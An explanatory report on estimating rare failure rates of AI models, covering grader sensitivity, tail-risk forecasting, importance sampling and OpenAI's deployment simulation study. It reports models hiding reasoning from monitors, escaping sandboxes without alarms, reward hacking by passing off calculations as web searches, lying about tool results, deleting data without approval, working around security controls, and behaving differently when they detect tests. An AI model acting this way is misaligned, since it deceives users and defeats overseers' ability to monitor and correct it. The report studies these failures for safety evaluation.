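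A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also decide to mislead a user and leave no sign of it for a grader to read.

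Newer models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. Graders could therefore miss misbehaviour that a model leaves out of its reasoning, but the result doesn't show that production measurements are already too low.

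Monitoring only a model's actions is also becoming less effective. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest one, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identified only by a code name, reached 32%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

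The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training made them better at predicting text. Later reinforcement learning, or training on text written by other models, can give them more control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

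This makes it harder to compare one model with the next. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If that had reduced the graders' sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the number of flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. There is no evidence of so large a drop, and Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. But we would need a new estimate of the graders' sensitivity for each model to know how much of the improvement is real.

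### The smallest rate a sample can rule out

Even a perfect grader can find only what is in the sample. Suppose a known behaviour occurs in a fraction r of replies. The chance that a sample of n replies contains no cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a perfect grader checks 700,000 replies and finds no cases, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000.

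It is harder to rule out a new type of failure, because no grader has instructions to look for it. Before examining GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at or above a certain rate. They set the rate according to what their audit could be expected to detect. They assumed that the audit would notice any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there would be no more than 10 such types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing one or more types above the threshold. The calculation then goes as follows:

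1. Split the 5% between the 10 possible types, which allows each a 0.5% chance of being missed. The chance of missing any of them can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5%.
2. Find how many cases of a type the sample must contain on average for there to be only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. An average of 10 is far too low, because the sample would then fall short about 46% of the time. The answer is about 20.
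3. Divide 20 by the sample size of 700,000. The threshold is 0.0000286, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

The threshold is the smallest rate θ for which P(Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05 ÷ 10. This threshold is almost seven times the limit for a known behaviour in a sample of the same size.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type. That supports the prediction, but a behaviour just under the threshold would still occur about 28,000 times a day in a service that produces a billion replies a day.

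The assumption that the audit detects everything that appears 10 times is also optimistic, because ten similar replies among 700,000 are easy to overlook. The audit would have found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, but Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence of its sensitivity, drawn from one relatively common behaviour. If the audit needed 100 cases to detect a pattern, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 18 per 100,000.

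Much rarer failures will probably not appear in a sample of one million conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in the sample is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. The team would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. To meet the audit's 10-case rule with the same margin as before, it would need 200 million.

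### Looking where failures are likely

A team can find rarer failures by sampling some conversations more heavily than others. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure occurs only in conversations about dangerous chemicals, and that these make up one conversation in 1,000. Within that group the failure rate is one in 10,000, so a million of those conversations would contain about 100 cases. The team would then divide the group's rate by 1,000 to get the rate for the whole service. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, known as stratified sampling, for future versions of deployment simulation. But the team has to guess where the failures are, and if it samples only the chemistry conversations, it will miss any failures elsewhere.

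### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A model's replies to the same request vary, so a request that gets a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, calls the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases, so they can be forecast from a small test.

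For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer could therefore forecast harmful answers at a larger scale even if it saw none in the test of 1,000 requests.

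This relationship is a power law between the logarithm of the highest probability and the number of requests. To fit it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For the riskiest requests, plotting the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher against the score gives roughly a straight line. They fit the line to the 10 highest scores in the test and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record values such as the worst flood in a century.

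For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

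The direction of the errors matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The power-law method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, highlights a more favourable result. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also gave models multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. In that test, the average error in the forecast probability for the worst question was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

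A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can still be enough for some decisions. If the forecast is one harmful answer in a billion requests, a developer might accept the risk even if the true rate is ten times higher. If the forecast is a hundred harmful answers a day, the developer needs to act even if the true number is ten times lower.

None of these forecasts was tested on real users. In the chemical and biological tests, the requests that stood in for deployment came from the same generator as the test requests, which is the best case for the method. Jones and colleagues also usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of full replies. That probability can differ from the chance of getting any useful harmful answer. Because the line depends on only 10 requests, a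 few unusual ones can change the forecast considerably.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate the chance of any harmful reply with less computation. They first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models to show how much a test with one reply per request can miss. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 replies to each, it had replied harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one reply per request.

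Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely. They sample from this version and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

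estimated risk = average of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe model), with harmless replies counting as zero

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in 10 and the original does so one time in 10,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. If each counts as one thousandth of a case, they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original would probably have included no harmful replies. In the researchers' tests, this weighting method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

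Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 19%. A safe result on one test prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer safely when real users word the same request differently.

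Results from many prompts are more informative. Angell and colleagues produced 7,725 reworded requests and estimated the risk of each. They could reliably predict from 30% of the requests how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk. Both sets came from the same source, as in the work by Jones and colleagues.

The method requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which developers have but outside evaluators of a closed model usually do not. A grader still has to recognise harmful replies, and graders make mistakes. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and the requests came from small ready-made sets. Angell and colleagues suggest modelling ordinary, harmless requests next, so that the estimates reflect normal use. A deployment team already has such requests in its logs.

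### New kinds of use

Importance sampling works only if the unsafe model has some chance of producing every reply that the original can produce. Similarly, a team can give extra weight to rare requests, but not to requests that could not have appeared in its old conversations.

Suppose the company lets its support agent issue refunds directly, where before it could only promise them. If the payment system is slow to respond, the agent might send the same refund twice. No earlier conversation contains this failure, because the agent had no way to send money. A power law fitted to those conversations could forecast the worst improper promises but not double payments. Williams and colleagues similarly note that, in deployment simulation, even heavier sampling of risky conversations won't be enough if a model gains new abilities that old conversations don't prompt it to use.

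Attackers can also change the distribution of requests. Jones and colleagues assume that people trying to misuse a model don't adapt to its answers. But someone who finds a prompt that works can post it online, and a request that used to appear once in 10 million conversations might appear thousands of times the next day.

Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test, a release to a small group of users, can partly make up for differences between test requests and real ones, though not for later changes in use. The company could give the refund tool to a few customers first and check every payment. If 10,000 sessions passed without a double refund, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 in 10,000. A million sessions could still produce about 300 double refunds if the rate were close to that limit.

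## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

If a failure occurs at least a few times in every 100,000 replies, a developer can forecast its rate before release and learn within weeks whether the forecast was right. The fullest public test is the deployment simulation study that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four OpenAI releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each in the "Thinking" version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's researchers made the forecasts, ran the graders and measured the outcomes. The conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study in full.

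### How the simulation works

A deployment simulation shows what a new model would have written in place of an older model's replies in real conversations. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers used conversations between people and GPT-5.2. The method has five steps.

1. Sample. The researchers choose user messages at random from the older model's traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
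2. Regenerate. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the live service as the researchers can make them. It writes only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.
3. Audit. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
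4. Forecast. The researchers add anything important to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour and count the flags. If the grader flags 20 of every 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. Check. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic. They ask whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were.

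The older model wrote all the earlier replies in these conversations, which limits how realistic the simulation can be. Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 for something borderline, gets it, and then asks for something worse. GPT-5.4 might have refused the first request, in which case the user might never have made the second.

### Twenty behaviours and two simpler forecasts

The study tracks 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing tool results.

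A simulation is worth running only if it forecasts more accurately than methods that take less effort, so the researchers compared it with two such methods. The first, the previous-rate baseline, predicts that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

The second uses Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult conversations that OpenAI relies on for its system cards and launch decisions. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To predict a direction, the researchers checked whether the new model failed on more of the prompts than the old one. To predict a rate, they fitted a line for each category:

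ln(production rate) = α × ln(failure rate on the prompts) + β

This baseline is weak because they had only three earlier models from which to estimate its two unknowns, α and β. It was weakest for extremism, where none of the three models had failed on any prompt. The fit predicted an extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

### Two ways to score a forecast

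The study's main descriptive measure is the factor error, the larger of forecast ÷ outcome and outcome ÷ forecast. A forecast of 10 against an outcome of 20 has the same factor error as a forecast of 200 against an outcome of 100. The ratio is infinite if one of the numbers is zero, so the researchers first apply Jeffreys smoothing to each rate:

smoothed rate = (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

K is the number of flagged replies and N is the number of replies graded. If the grader flags nothing in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000. If it flags 400, smoothing barely changes the rate.

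For their formal tests the researchers used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p, the penalty per reply is:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower penalty is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest penalty on average. Smoothing matters here too, because a forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if a single case occurred.

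The two measures can give very different impressions. The table compares them for "lying about tools" (misstating or inventing a tool's results) and "calculator hacking" (presenting a calculation as a web search). Rates and penalties are per 100,000 turns.

| | Lying about tools | Calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's rate in production | 65.0 | 11.0 |
| Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | 198.2 | 1.7 |
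| GPT-5.4's rate in production | 206.8 | 35.2 |
| Factor error of the simulation | 1.04 | 21 |
| Factor error of the previous rate | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Simulation's penalty minus the previous rate's | −97.4 | +57.0 |

The previous rate was too low by a factor of 3.2 in both categories. The simulation almost eliminated that error for lying about tools but made it much worse for calculator hacking, where it forecast a steep fall and the rate tripled. The miss on calculator hacking is far more striking than the success on lying about tools when judged by factor error, but the success outweighs the miss by 97 points to 57 when judged by likelihood.

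Likelihood favours the success because its penalty grows with the number of cases. If a behaviour is rare and the forecast is too low by a factor of k, the forecast costs roughly this much more than a perfect one:

extra penalty ≈ outcome rate × (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

The part in brackets is about 0.47 when k is 3.2 and 2.09 when k is 21. For calculator hacking, the simulation therefore loses an extra 35.2 × (2.09 − 0.47), or 57 points, because of its larger error. For lying about tools, the previous rate loses 206.8 × 0.47, or 97 points, because of its error.

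This weighting makes sense statistically, since rates based on more cases are better measured, but it suits a safety team less well. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm 3.7 times per 100,000 turns, so the penalty for misjudging that rate by a given factor is about one fifty-sixth of the penalty for the same error in the rate of lying about tools. Overestimates are also penalized more than underestimates, although underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. The penalty for forecasting twice the true rate is about 0.31 times that rate, compared with 0.19 times for forecasting half of it.

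Williams and colleagues say they care most about large factor errors but chose likelihood because factor error is hard to use in a statistical test. Neither measure is weighted by how much harm a behaviour does, so a needless request for confirmation, another of the 20 categories, counts the same as encouragement of a delusion.

### What the simulation predicted well

The study's best result is that the simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes, in which the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The nine categories that Challenging Prompts cover had 13 such changes across three releases. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 and Challenging Prompts for 7. Over all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for about 84% of the large changes.

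The results for hateful content show why forecasting could matter. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, it reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2 on Challenging Prompts, with statistically significant improvements on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. Failure rates in both categories fell in production, but the rate of hateful replies more than doubled, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000. The simulated rate had risen from 14.3 to 25.1, which underestimated the increase but still gave clear warning of it. The failure rate on the hate prompts had also risen, from 2.1% to 5.7%, though OpenAI's summary did not single this out.

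The forecast rates were also often close to the observed rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 over 60 pairs, one for each behaviour in each release.

That correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some behaviours occur a hundred times as often as others, and a forecaster who knows only which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast. The median error for that release is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

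The errors were also lopsided. For GPT-5.4, nine of the simulation's 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine underestimated the failure rate.

### Large changes are known only afterwards

A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Challenging Prompts did slightly better on the 14 smaller changes, with 9 correct predictions to the simulation's 8.

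Challenging Prompts missed six large changes, three of them in extremism, where neither the earlier nor the later models failed any prompt. The researchers counted these ties as wrong, which is reasonable because a test that every model passes perfectly can't show a change. Without extremism, though, the gap on large changes is much smaller, with the simulation correct on 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10.

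It is more useful for the developer to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change, which can be checked using the study's published figures. In the same 27 cases, the simulation predicted a change of at least a factor of 1.5 about 12 times, and it got the direction right in 10 of them. When it predicted a smaller change, it was right in 10 of 15. A large predicted change is therefore good evidence of the direction, though less reliable than a success rate of 12 in 13.

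Both wrong predictions were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that rates of violent wrongdoing and graphic violence would fall sharply, but violent wrongdoing rose by a quarter and graphic violence barely changed. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted increase is real or an artefact of the method.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made by people who had not seen the outcomes. The researchers made the others retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the simulation and Challenging Prompts each correctly predicted the direction of seven of nine changes. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of all four large changes, and Challenging Prompts did so for two.

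### Assuming that nothing changes

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline for GPT-5.4. The results did not support this. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and the test gave p = 0.66.

If the two methods were equally good, each category would be as likely to favour one as the other. To test this, the researchers take the 20 differences in penalty, try every possible combination of plus and minus signs, and count how often the average favours the simulation at least as much as the actual average does. This was true of 66% of the roughly one million combinations.

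Three common or badly forecast behaviours largely decided the result. When the differences over all 20 categories are added up, the simulation was about 65 points behind. It lost 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and gained 97 on lying about tools. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put it 35 points ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it 162 behind.

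The fabricated-facts figures may be unreliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the grader for this category has lower precision, so more of its flags are false. Removing personal details from conversations may also make some honest replies look fabricated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). These are reasons to distrust the category, but dropping it after seeing the result would be a poor way to defend the hypothesis.

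Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to GPT-5.4's similarity to GPT-5.2 and partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when little has changed. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in only 3 of the 9 categories where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in 8 of the 11 where it changed by more.

The 8 of 11 result makes the simulation look better than it is, because it covers only categories with large changes, where the previous rate was bound to be wrong. The 3 of 9 result makes it look worse than it is. OpenAI focuses on large changes because they matter most in a risk assessment, which is true. The previous-rate baseline can never predict an increase, so a developer who relied on it would have had no reason to expect lying about tools to triple.

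Over the nine shared categories, the simulation's total penalty was 55 points lower than that of the rates calculated from Challenging Prompts, but only about 3 points lower than the penalty for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. A forecaster who assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would therefore have gained most of the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts.

### A forecast revised after release

Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their predictions and methods before they see the results, so they can't adjust either to fit the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, but the forecasts in the paper differ from the ones they first filed.

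They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same behaviours, scoring rule and statistical tests. The measurement period had ended more than three weeks earlier, but according to the paper nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A calculation error had made the Challenging Prompts baseline look worse than it was. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse too. They corrected both mistakes, although each correction weakened the case for their method.

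Williams and colleagues report all three stages. Each cell gives the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower penalty, then the p-value of the test on the average.

| Stage | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
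| Revised forecasts, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Correcting the copying mistake moved the total by about 220 points. That correction alone explains why the average favoured the simulation in April but favoured the previous rate afterwards.

The final comparison with Challenging Prompts has a p-value just under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers say the comparison should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Nine categories allow only 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the observed combination does, so a small change in one category could push the p-value over the threshold.

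OpenAI called the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered when it announced the study, but the paper uses the more careful term "outcome-blinded". The difference matters because a forecast revised in April could not have informed a release in March. The forecasts made before release did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin. Readers also have to take the team's word that nobody looked at the outcomes early, since a registry records only when someone files a forecast.

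None of this suggests that the researchers adjusted the forecasts to match the results. They disclosed the revision and both mistakes, and reported that their main hypothesis failed. But the study supports the claim that the improved simulation can predict behaviour more strongly than the claim that OpenAI had good forecasts when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

### Separating two sources of error

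Rerunning the simulation on the new model's own conversations after release separates the errors caused by the simulated service from those caused by outdated conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared three rates:

- A, the original forecast, with GPT-5.4 replying in GPT-5.2's conversations
- B, a new simulation, with GPT-5.4 replying in its own production conversations
- C, GPT-5.4's real rate in production

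The gap between A and B comes from the conversations, and the gap between B and C comes from the simulated service. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

A ÷ C = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C)

If A is half of B, and B is a fifth of C, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated service. Williams and colleagues calculate that if the simulation had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulated service must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so an unrealistic setting could plausibly suppress it.

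The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service. They have since changed this. Tools whose results depend on the outside world are a harder problem, though the researchers' experiments with simulated tools were promising.

OpenAI considers it good news that the simulated service caused the largest errors, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. This reasoning is fair for the releases in the study, which followed one another within a few months and did much the same job. Changes in users' conversations could cause far more error if a new model's abilities led people to use it differently. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming their results would hold in that case.

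A developer also can't calculate this breakdown before the release it describes, because B requires users' conversations with the new model. Until then, the developer can only simulate the old model in conversations users had with it, and compare the simulated rate with the real one. If the simulation misrepresents the old model, it will probably misrepresent the new one too. A good match is weaker evidence about the new model, which might use a badly simulated tool that the old one ignored.

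### Rates that move while the model stays the same

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. The researchers began measuring outcomes on 12 March, when even the newest of these conversations were almost six weeks old. They had chosen a long period to cover a wide range of uses and reduce seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

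They changed their minds after tracking the weekly rate of each behaviour during the three earlier deployments. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a deployment than between models, but for the quarter of behaviours whose rates varied most, the difference between models was larger.

The weekly changes could reflect different users, different topics or OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions. GPT-5.4 is missing from this analysis because its data covered only two weeks.

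These movements limit how accurate any forecast can be. If the support agent promises improper refunds in 15 of every 100,000 replies in one week and 30 in another, with no change to the model, a forecast of 20 would look slightly too high or clearly too low depending on which week the team measured. A rate from one fortnight is therefore an imperfect standard, and for many behaviours a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 may be about as good as a forecaster can expect. A developer could make the check fairer by forecasting a range and measuring the outcome over several periods.

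The weekly variation also affects the previous-rate baseline, which the researchers calculated from the whole December and January period. GPT-5.2's rate in the last weeks before GPT-5.4's release might have been a harder baseline to beat.

### Finding calculator hacking in hindsight

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and its rate in that model was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. A user who sees a web search might reasonably believe the model has looked something up, when it has only done a calculation.

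Apart from this habit, OpenAI's researchers know of no significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT across these releases. Their audit could have caught it before release in simulated conversations that came from GPT-5, which didn't have the habit. Ordinary requests were enough to bring it out in GPT-5.1, so nobody had to think of writing a test for it.

But the researchers already knew what was there, and the later forecasting error for GPT-5.4 shows how the audit could fail. A simulation of 200,000 conversations would contain three or four cases of calculator hacking at the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, compared with about 70 at the real rate of 35.2. The researchers assume their audit needs ten. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it in a simulation of that size, even though it was common enough in production for the audit to find.

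A realistic simulation is therefore as important for finding new failures as for predicting the rates of known ones. A larger simulation would help only if the behaviour still occurred in it.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts from deployment simulation in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy before any other safeguards were applied. It described the method as experimental and warned that some of the estimates had significant biases.

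The July card for GPT-5.6 covers three models but gives forecasts only for the flagship, Sol. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. Only two predicted changes passed its statistical test: a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall in bad responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test was lenient and would flag about one in ten comparisons by chance even if nothing had changed. OpenAI also predicted that Sol would misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often. It saw no calculator hacking in the simulation and found no new kind of misalignment in its audit.

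This card also lets readers judge the simulation before any outcomes exist. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in its own conversations and compared the results with the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

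However, the card does not include a check of the forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. The forecast for harassment was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both in the same way. Most of that sixfold drop must therefore come from changes in measurement. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old graders and software running until it has measured the outcomes, even if it has since built better ones.

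OpenAI also used a simulation to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or working around security controls, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored how staff actually used the model, it saw increases of similar size. This check is rougher than the one for GPT-5.4, but it covers work in which a single failure can do much more damage.

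In August, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models that ChatGPT uses. The safety tests in the update's card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), include Challenging Prompts but no deployment simulation. In simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users, unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for the new Sol. OpenAI's online experiments found no such increase, and the company said it would investigate the discrepancy. A deployment simulation based on ordinary conversations might have shown, before those experiments, whether the increase was likely to affect typical users.

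For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI forecast behaviour only in its staff's coding work. Its simulation of that work produced the drop in serious flags described earlier, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra, which is too large to be chance. The card's main sections on safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT.

GPT-5.4 therefore appears to be the only model for which OpenAI has published both a full set of numerical forecasts and the outcomes. No other developer appears to publish forecasts of this kind.

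## Whether the test conditions match real use

A developer can check whether a test is realistic, without counting failures, by seeing whether a model can tell the test transcripts from production transcripts. If it can, the candidate model might also detect the test and behave differently. The comparison needs production transcripts because some real use also looks like a test, such as when a student asks for help with a school assignment. A realistic test can therefore arouse some suspicion, as long as real use arouses about as much.

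A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the support agent promises improper refunds in 20 of every 100,000 replies when it believes the customer is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of test tickets, the measured rate will be 0.2 per 100,000. If it also mistakes 5% of real tickets for tests, the rate in production will be 19 per 100,000. The test result would be too low by a factor of 95, even with a perfect grader and perfectly chosen tickets.

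### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- Detection when asked. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole transcript and decides whether it comes from real use or an evaluation.
- Unprompted statements. A monitor searches the model's chain of thought for explicit reasoning that it is in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.
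- Metagaming. A monitor searches the chain of thought for reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) explains that a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch a violation, and this behavior would be undesirable in production too. In one test with an impossible coding task, a model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer.

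As Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a model's unprompted statements that it is being tested give a lower bound on its awareness, because it can recognize a test without mentioning it. Detection when asked is probably closer to an upper bound, since the model might not have recognized the test without the question.

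### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real conversations

Williams and colleagues applied these measures to hundreds of thousands of real GPT-5.2 conversations, a deployment simulation in which GPT-5.2 replied again in its own past conversations, and a range of traditional tests. The scheming tests check whether a model will deceive people or secretly work against their instructions.

| Material | Taken for a test when asked | States that it is in a test | Metagaming |
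|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

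The detector relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

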